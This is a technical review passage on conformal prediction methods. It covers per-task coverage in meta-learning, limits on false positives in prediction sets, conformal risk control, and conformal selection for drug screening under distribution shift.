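Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, object to a guarantee that holds only on average over tasks. If the tasks are regions where a self-driving car operates, or groups of patients, they want the guarantee to hold in each one. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, their method gives coverage of at least $1-\varepsilon$ on at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of new tasks. It computes a cautious cut-off for each calibration task, then picks one shared cut-off high enough for nearly all of them.

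They tested this on miniImageNet with five classes, five examples of each, ε = α = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. Their method kept the error rate at or below 10% on at least 90% of test tasks, and the 2021 method did not. The results were the same on FewRel and on US health survey data, where the task was to predict heart attacks in different states. These results support the objection but don't contradict the 2021 theorem, which doesn't limit the error rate for any given share of tasks.

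The stronger guarantee requires many more tasks. With fewer than 225 calibration tasks at these settings, the method cannot exclude any answer. Even with δ = 0.1, it would need 45, one more than the 44 test assays in the 2021 experiments. Park, Lee and colleagues used 500 image tasks with 2,500 calibration examples each. They could create that many by randomly choosing five of 16 classes for each task, but chemists can't create new assays by recombining old ones.

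In *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction*, Park, Cohen and Simeone (2022) guarantee coverage for every task individually, averaging only over examples from that task. They use auxiliary tasks to find starting parameters from which a model quickly learns to give small prediction sets. Calibration uses the new task's own examples, and cross-validation lets each example serve for both training and calibration. The guarantee therefore holds even if the auxiliary tasks are unsuitable, though the sets may be larger.

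In one test, the model had to distinguish two types of radio signal using nine examples. Standard methods returned both labels, which is uninformative. The new method returned smaller sets and kept its 90% coverage on individual tasks, while the 2021 approach fell short on some of them. But the theorem requires a tolerance of at least $1/(s+1)$, where $s$ is the number of examples, so 16 examples cannot give 95% coverage. The experiments used the fewest examples the theorem allows, nine for 90% coverage and four for 80%. In a simulation with 80 or more examples per task, methods without auxiliary tasks did better.

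With 16 examples, a task's own data cannot guarantee 95% coverage for that task, and other tasks cannot fully make up for this. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) proves that guaranteeing coverage in each separate environment is impossible in general, although approximate versions of the guarantee can hold.

### Fewer tasks, or no new labels

Recent work on grouped data has reduced the number of auxiliary tasks needed. With ten calibration groups, the method of Lee and colleagues gives infinite 95% intervals, because the infinite score has a weight of 1/11, which is more than 5%. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) gives part of that weight to the new group's own observations. The method uses half of these observations to adjust the prediction to the group and adds the scores of the other half to the calibration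 scores. The new group usually has fewer observations than the others, so the method assigns it the size of a randomly chosen group and treats the missing observations as infinite scores. In a simulation with groups of 21, the 95% intervals became finite once the new group had 14 observations.

They also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in different areas of California, with a coverage target of 90%. With 20 observations from the new area, the average interval width fell from about \$531,000 to \$175,000, and coverage fell from 98% to 94%, still above the target. Standard conformal prediction on the same 20 observations gave an average width of about \$211,000. The guarantee still holds on average over groups, and it assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its data.

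Other methods make up for the missing labels with different kinds of data. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) matches the few real scores to those of a large synthetic calibration set and takes the cut-off from that set. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) combines labelled data from a source task with unlabelled data from the new one, because prediction set sizes vary greatly from one small calibration set to another. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) needs no labels from the new setting, such as a changed sensor, but it needs unlabelled pairs of observations that link the old setting to the new one.

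*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) applies exchangeability of tasks to a different problem, estimating how far results from synthetic data lie from results on real data. The 2021 experiments were constructed so that their tasks were exchangeable. The 2026 paper also allows for tasks that are not. Past tasks can be weighted by relevance, and the coverage guarantee includes an explicit penalty for any departure from exchangeability.

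## Limiting the number of wrong answers in the set

In their ICML 2022 paper, Fisch and colleagues let the user limit the number of false positives, or wrong answers in the prediction set. They suggest setting the limit, k, by dividing the budget by the cost of a wrong answer. A chemist who can afford to lose \$10,000 on failed tests at \$500 each would set k to 20. The limit means the set may miss some or even all of the correct answers, but chemists can often accept this because one effective drug may be enough. The limit also makes sense when no candidate is correct, because an empty set satisfies it, whereas no set could satisfy a requirement to include a correct answer.

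The method offers two guarantees. If FP is the number of false positives in the set for a new input, the first guarantee limits its average and the second limits the chance that it exceeds k:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FP}]\le k\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\mathrm{FP}\le k)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Neither guarantee implies the other. With k = 5, sets that have four wrong answers on half of all inputs and six on the other half meet the first guarantee, but not the second at δ = 0.1. Sets that have five wrong answers on 90% of inputs and 100 on the other 10% meet the second but not the first, because they average 14.5 wrong answers. Both guarantees are marginal, like the coverage guarantee. The method is designed to achieve a high true positive rate (the average share of the correct answers that the set includes) within the limit, but it does not guarantee a specific rate.

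### From a ranking to a threshold

The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Rank the candidates.** A base model estimates each candidate's probability of being correct, and the algorithm keeps the top $B$. Fisch and colleagues used $B=100$.
2. **Build nested sets.** The first set contains the top candidate, the second the top two, and so on up to all 100. This leaves 100 sets to consider instead of $2^{100}$.
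3. **Score each set.** A small neural network estimates how many of its members are wrong.
4. **Calibrate a threshold** on past inputs with known answers.
5. **Return the largest set** that scores below the threshold.

The network in step 3 is a DeepSets model, a design for inputs that have no order. It transforms each member's probability separately, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability for every possible number of wrong answers. For the first guarantee, the set's score is the expected number of wrong answers. For the second, it is the estimated probability of more than k wrong answers. If the base model's probabilities were accurate, adding up one minus each member's probability would give the expected number without a network. The network can learn to correct for errors in those probabilities.

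For calibration example $i$, let $W_i(t)$ be the number of wrong answers in the largest set that scores below $t$, or zero if no set does. For the first guarantee, the threshold is

$$T=\sup\Big\{t:\ \frac{B+\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i(t)}{n+1}\le k\Big\}.$$

With 999 calibration examples, $B=100$ and k = 5, the numerator can be at most 5,000. Subtracting $B$ leaves at most 4,900 false positives across the calibration set, or about 4.9 per example. With 19 examples, the numerator can be at most 100, which equals $B$, so the threshold must be low enough to produce no false positives. With 18 or fewer, no threshold qualifies and the algorithm always returns an empty set. A smaller $B$ reduces the number of examples needed, but the algorithm can then never return a correct answer ranked below the top $B$. The second guarantee does not involve $B$. With 999 examples and δ = 0.1, at least 900 of them must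 have k or fewer false positives.

Like the infinite score in standard calibration, the $B$ in the formula stands for the worst case for the new example, here 100 false positives. Using the worst case can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold never adds wrong answers to the set, so under exchangeability the new example's expected number of false positives is at most k.

The limit on wrong answers holds regardless of the network's accuracy. If the network always estimates half the true number of wrong answers, calibration compensates by halving the threshold. Less consistent errors reduce the number of true positives, because the algorithm then returns long lists with many wrong answers for some inputs and stops too early on others.

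### Molecules, objects and names

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was molecule screening, with requests again drawn from ChEMBL, but each request specified two properties instead of the three in the 2020 experiment. The 5,000 test requests involved combinations of properties and molecules that the scoring model had not seen in training. The second task was to find and label objects in 3,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The third was to find the names of people, places and organisations in 3,453 sentences from the CoNLL dataset. In each of 1,000 trials, they used a random 80% of the test examples for calibration and the rest for evaluation.

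The preprint of February 2022 gives these true positive rates for screening, in per cent:

| Limit k | Average, fixed-size list | Average, sum | Average, DeepSets | 90% of sets, fixed-size list | 90% of sets, sum | 90% of sets, DeepSets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.8 | 34.1 | 36.1 | 20.5 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| 15 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 59.9 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 55.3 |
| 25 | 68.0 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 55.7 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
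| 35 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 66.2 | 74.0 | 79.0 |

The fixed-size list returns the same number of top candidates for every request and has no guarantee. "Sum" uses the same calibration as the new method but replaces the network with the sum of uncertainties. At k = 5, most of the improvement over the fixed-size list comes from letting the set size vary, and the network adds two percentage points. Part of that improvement arises because the fixed-size list used less of its false-positive budget, averaging 4.59 false positives against 4.98 for the new method. At k = 35, the sum does as well as the network under the average guarantee. Under the probability guarantee, the sum is still five points behind, probably because the network estimates the chance of exceeding k directly.

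Some flexible rules do not outperform a fixed list. A single probability cut-off for all molecules, calibrated the same way, recovered only 27.5% at k = 5. An older conformal method that limits the chance of including any wrong answer recovered 2.5%.

Fisch and colleagues also grouped the sets by size and checked whether any group broke the limit, which would suggest that an acceptable average hides bad results on some inputs. The network typically produced smaller violations than the sum or the single cut-off. Its advantage in true positives was smaller for objects and names, where there are fewer correct answers. In the CoNLL data, 20.2% of sentences contain no names and count as a true positive rate of zero, so no method can score above about 80%.

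For comparison, they ran a conformal method designed to include every correct answer for 90% of requests. It recovered 97.2% of the correct molecules with an average of 63.6 false positives. When they allowed the new method the same number of false positives, it recovered 97.0%. The new method is therefore no better at distinguishing correct molecules from incorrect ones, but it lets the user choose a different balance between missing correct molecules and including incorrect ones.

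The screening test was easier than many real searches. A typical request had 15 correct molecules among its top 100 candidates, and every request had at least one. The chemistry experiment therefore never included a search in which no effective drug exists, the case that partly motivated the paper.

### The same rule for other errors

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended this calibration step to many other kinds of error. Fisch and Schuster are two of the five authors, and the false positive proof builds on a 2021 note by the other three. The user chooses a loss $L(\lambda)$ that is never more than some maximum $B$, where a higher $\lambda$ means more caution and never increases the loss. To keep the average loss at or below $\alpha$, the rule picks

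$$\hat\lambda=\inf\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{B+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

For false positives, the loss is the number of wrong answers, $\alpha$ is k, and a lower threshold is more cautious. For standard coverage, the loss is 1 if the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so $B$ is 1, and a larger set is more cautious. With 99 examples and a tolerance of 0.1, the numerator can be at most 10, which allows nine misses. The cut-off is then the 90th smallest score, as in standard conformal prediction.

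The loss can also be a fraction. In one experiment, a model marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss was 9.87%.

The rule can fail if more caution sometimes increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which the average loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. This matters for screening because removing an answer from a set, though more cautious, raises the proportion of wrong answers if the removed answer was correct.

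Replacing each loss with the worst loss at that level of caution or any higher one restores the guarantee, but the resulting sets are useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone. For example, if the top-ranked candidate is wrong, the set containing only that candidate is 100% wrong, so the modified loss is 100% for every larger set too. More recent work weakens the monotonicity requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof needs only a stable calibration algorithm, and that monotone losses are one way to get stability. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for choosing among a finite number of settings if the calibration set is large enough relative to that number.

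### Count or proportion

The false discovery rate is the average proportion of wrong answers among those returned, with an empty set counting as zero. Fisch and colleagues considered limiting this rate but decided that limiting the number of wrong answers suited their tasks better. Suppose a request has one correct answer, which the model ranks tenth. A chemist might gladly test ten molecules to find it, but 90% of that set is wrong. A limit low enough to exclude such a set would leave the request with an empty one, while a limit of 90% could allow hundreds of wrong molecules on other requests. Even if the candidates ranked 10th to 20th were all correct, the lowest possible proportion of wrong answers in a non-empty set would be 9/20, or 45%. Because the rate is an average, sets with a lower proportion of wrong answers could offset a few like these. The objection is therefore strongest when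 most requests have few correct answers.

A count has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the length of the list. Five wrong molecules are an excellent result in a list of 100 and a poor one in a list of six, but a limit of five allows both. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, argue for limiting the proportion of wrong answers in drug discovery, so that most of the money for follow-up tests goes to promising molecules. A coverage guarantee does not ensure this. On a dataset of 41,127 molecules tested against HIV, about 3% of them active, they selected every molecule whose 90% prediction set contained only the label "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, and more than 35% were inactive even at 99% coverage. The sets met their coverage targets because most of them contained both labels and so could not be wrong.

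Their alternative, conformal selection, compares each new molecule with $n$ calibration molecules of known activity. In its simplest form, a molecule's p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{inactive calibration molecules that score at least as high}\}}{n+1}.$$

The hypothesis under test is that a molecule is inactive, so a low p-value is evidence that it is active. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once, sorts the $m$ p-values and finds the largest $R$ for which the $R$-th smallest is at most $qR/m$, where $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then selects the $R$ molecules with the smallest p-values. For the procedure to select ten molecules out of 1,000 at $q=0.2$, the tenth smallest p-value must be 0.002 or less. On average, at most two inactive molecules among the 1,000 get a p-value that low, and two is 20% of the ten selected.

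On the HIV data, a limit of 10% gave a false discovery rate of 9.6%. The procedure selected about 26 of some 8,000 molecules and found only 8% of the active ones. At a limit of 50%, it selected 240 molecules and found 41% of the active ones.

Conformal selection works for a single target, given enough tested molecules that are exchangeable with the new ones, whereas the ICML method needs a history of many comparable requests, which a laboratory working on one disease may not have. Bai, Tang and colleagues from McGill University and the drug company Merck chose conformal selection for screening compounds in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery*. It limits the proportion of wrong answers only on average, so the proportion in a particular list can be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026)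 seeks bounds on the proportion in the list actually selected.

### When the new molecules are different

In the ICML experiment, Fisch and colleagues built the requests for calibrating the threshold and the requests for evaluating it from the same fifth of the ChEMBL molecules, which the scoring model had not been trained on. The results therefore don't show what happens when a chemist calibrates on old molecules and screens a new library.

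Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested this for coverage and for conformal selection. They predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and evaluated one model on molecules whose scaffolds (core structures) were not in its training data. When they calibrated on molecules with familiar scaffolds, 90% intervals covered only 84.1% of the new molecules, and selecting the most fat-soluble molecules with a 20% limit on the false discovery rate gave an actual rate of 30.3%. The model was more accurate on familiar scaffolds, so too few of the calibration molecules were high-scoring mistakes, and the p-values of new molecules were too low. The same mechanism could push a false positive count above k, although they did not test this.

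Calibrating on molecules with new scaffolds brought coverage to 90.4% and the false discovery rate to 16.5%. But this required 428 labelled molecules of this kind, and the procedure selected nothing in a third of the runs. The false discovery rate counts those runs as zero errors and gives large selections no more weight than small ones, so it stayed below 20% even though about 34% of all the molecules selected across the runs were wrong. Taking the same number of top-ranked molecules gave almost the same accuracy, so conformal selection only helped to decide how many to take.

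The loss of coverage varies between datasets. In the same study, coverage for predicting whether molecules enter the brain stayed above 90% with either calibration set. *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction* reports that coverage for polymers dropped from 89.9% to 85.1% on new scaffolds. *Beyond Heuristics* found that intervals for predicting molecular activity met their target but were wider than necessary.

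One fix is to give more weight to the calibration molecules that resemble the new ones. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, note that chemists often favour certain structures when choosing what to test, so the tested molecules are not representative. If a structural family makes up 10% of the calibration set and 40% of the new library, each of its calibration molecules gets a weight of 4. The reweighted p-values can lack a property that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof relies on, so Jin and Candès developed a new selection procedure with its own guarantee.

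Users usually have to estimate the weights, which work only if the relationship between structure and activity stays the same. The weights also cannot help with a family that is missing from the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same weighting to every loss their rule covers, including false positive counts, though for those counts each weight would apply to a whole request. For any other kind of shift, they bound how far the average loss can exceed its target. The bound grows with the maximum loss, which is 1 for coverage but 100 for false positives in the ICML setup.

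The share of active molecules can change as well. Past datasets often contain many successes, while most molecules in a new library are inactive. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, shows that if 20% of the calibration molecules and 80% of the new ones are inactive, the false discovery rate can be nearly 40% despite a 10% limit. Computing each new molecule's p-value by comparing it only with the inactive calibration molecules, and dividing by their number plus one, removes the problem if inactive molecules have the same distribution of scores in both populations. But with 199 inactive calibration molecules, no p-value can be lower than 1/200. A screen of 1,000 molecules at a 10% limit must then select at least 50 or none, and if fewer than 50 are active, any selection includes inactive molecules.

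If inactive molecules score differently in the new library, Choi proposes testing a random sample of that library first. The guarantee then no longer depends on the old data, but a small sample raises the minimum size of a nonempty selection. With 100 tested molecules, 80 of them inactive, the procedure must select either none of the remaining 1,000 or at least 100. Adding the 199 old inactive molecules to the comparison would reduce the minimum to 29, but the guarantee would again require old and new inactive molecules to score alike. Choi also derives a correction that restores the guarantee without that assumption, but the corrected procedure never selects a molecule that the random sample alone would have excluded.
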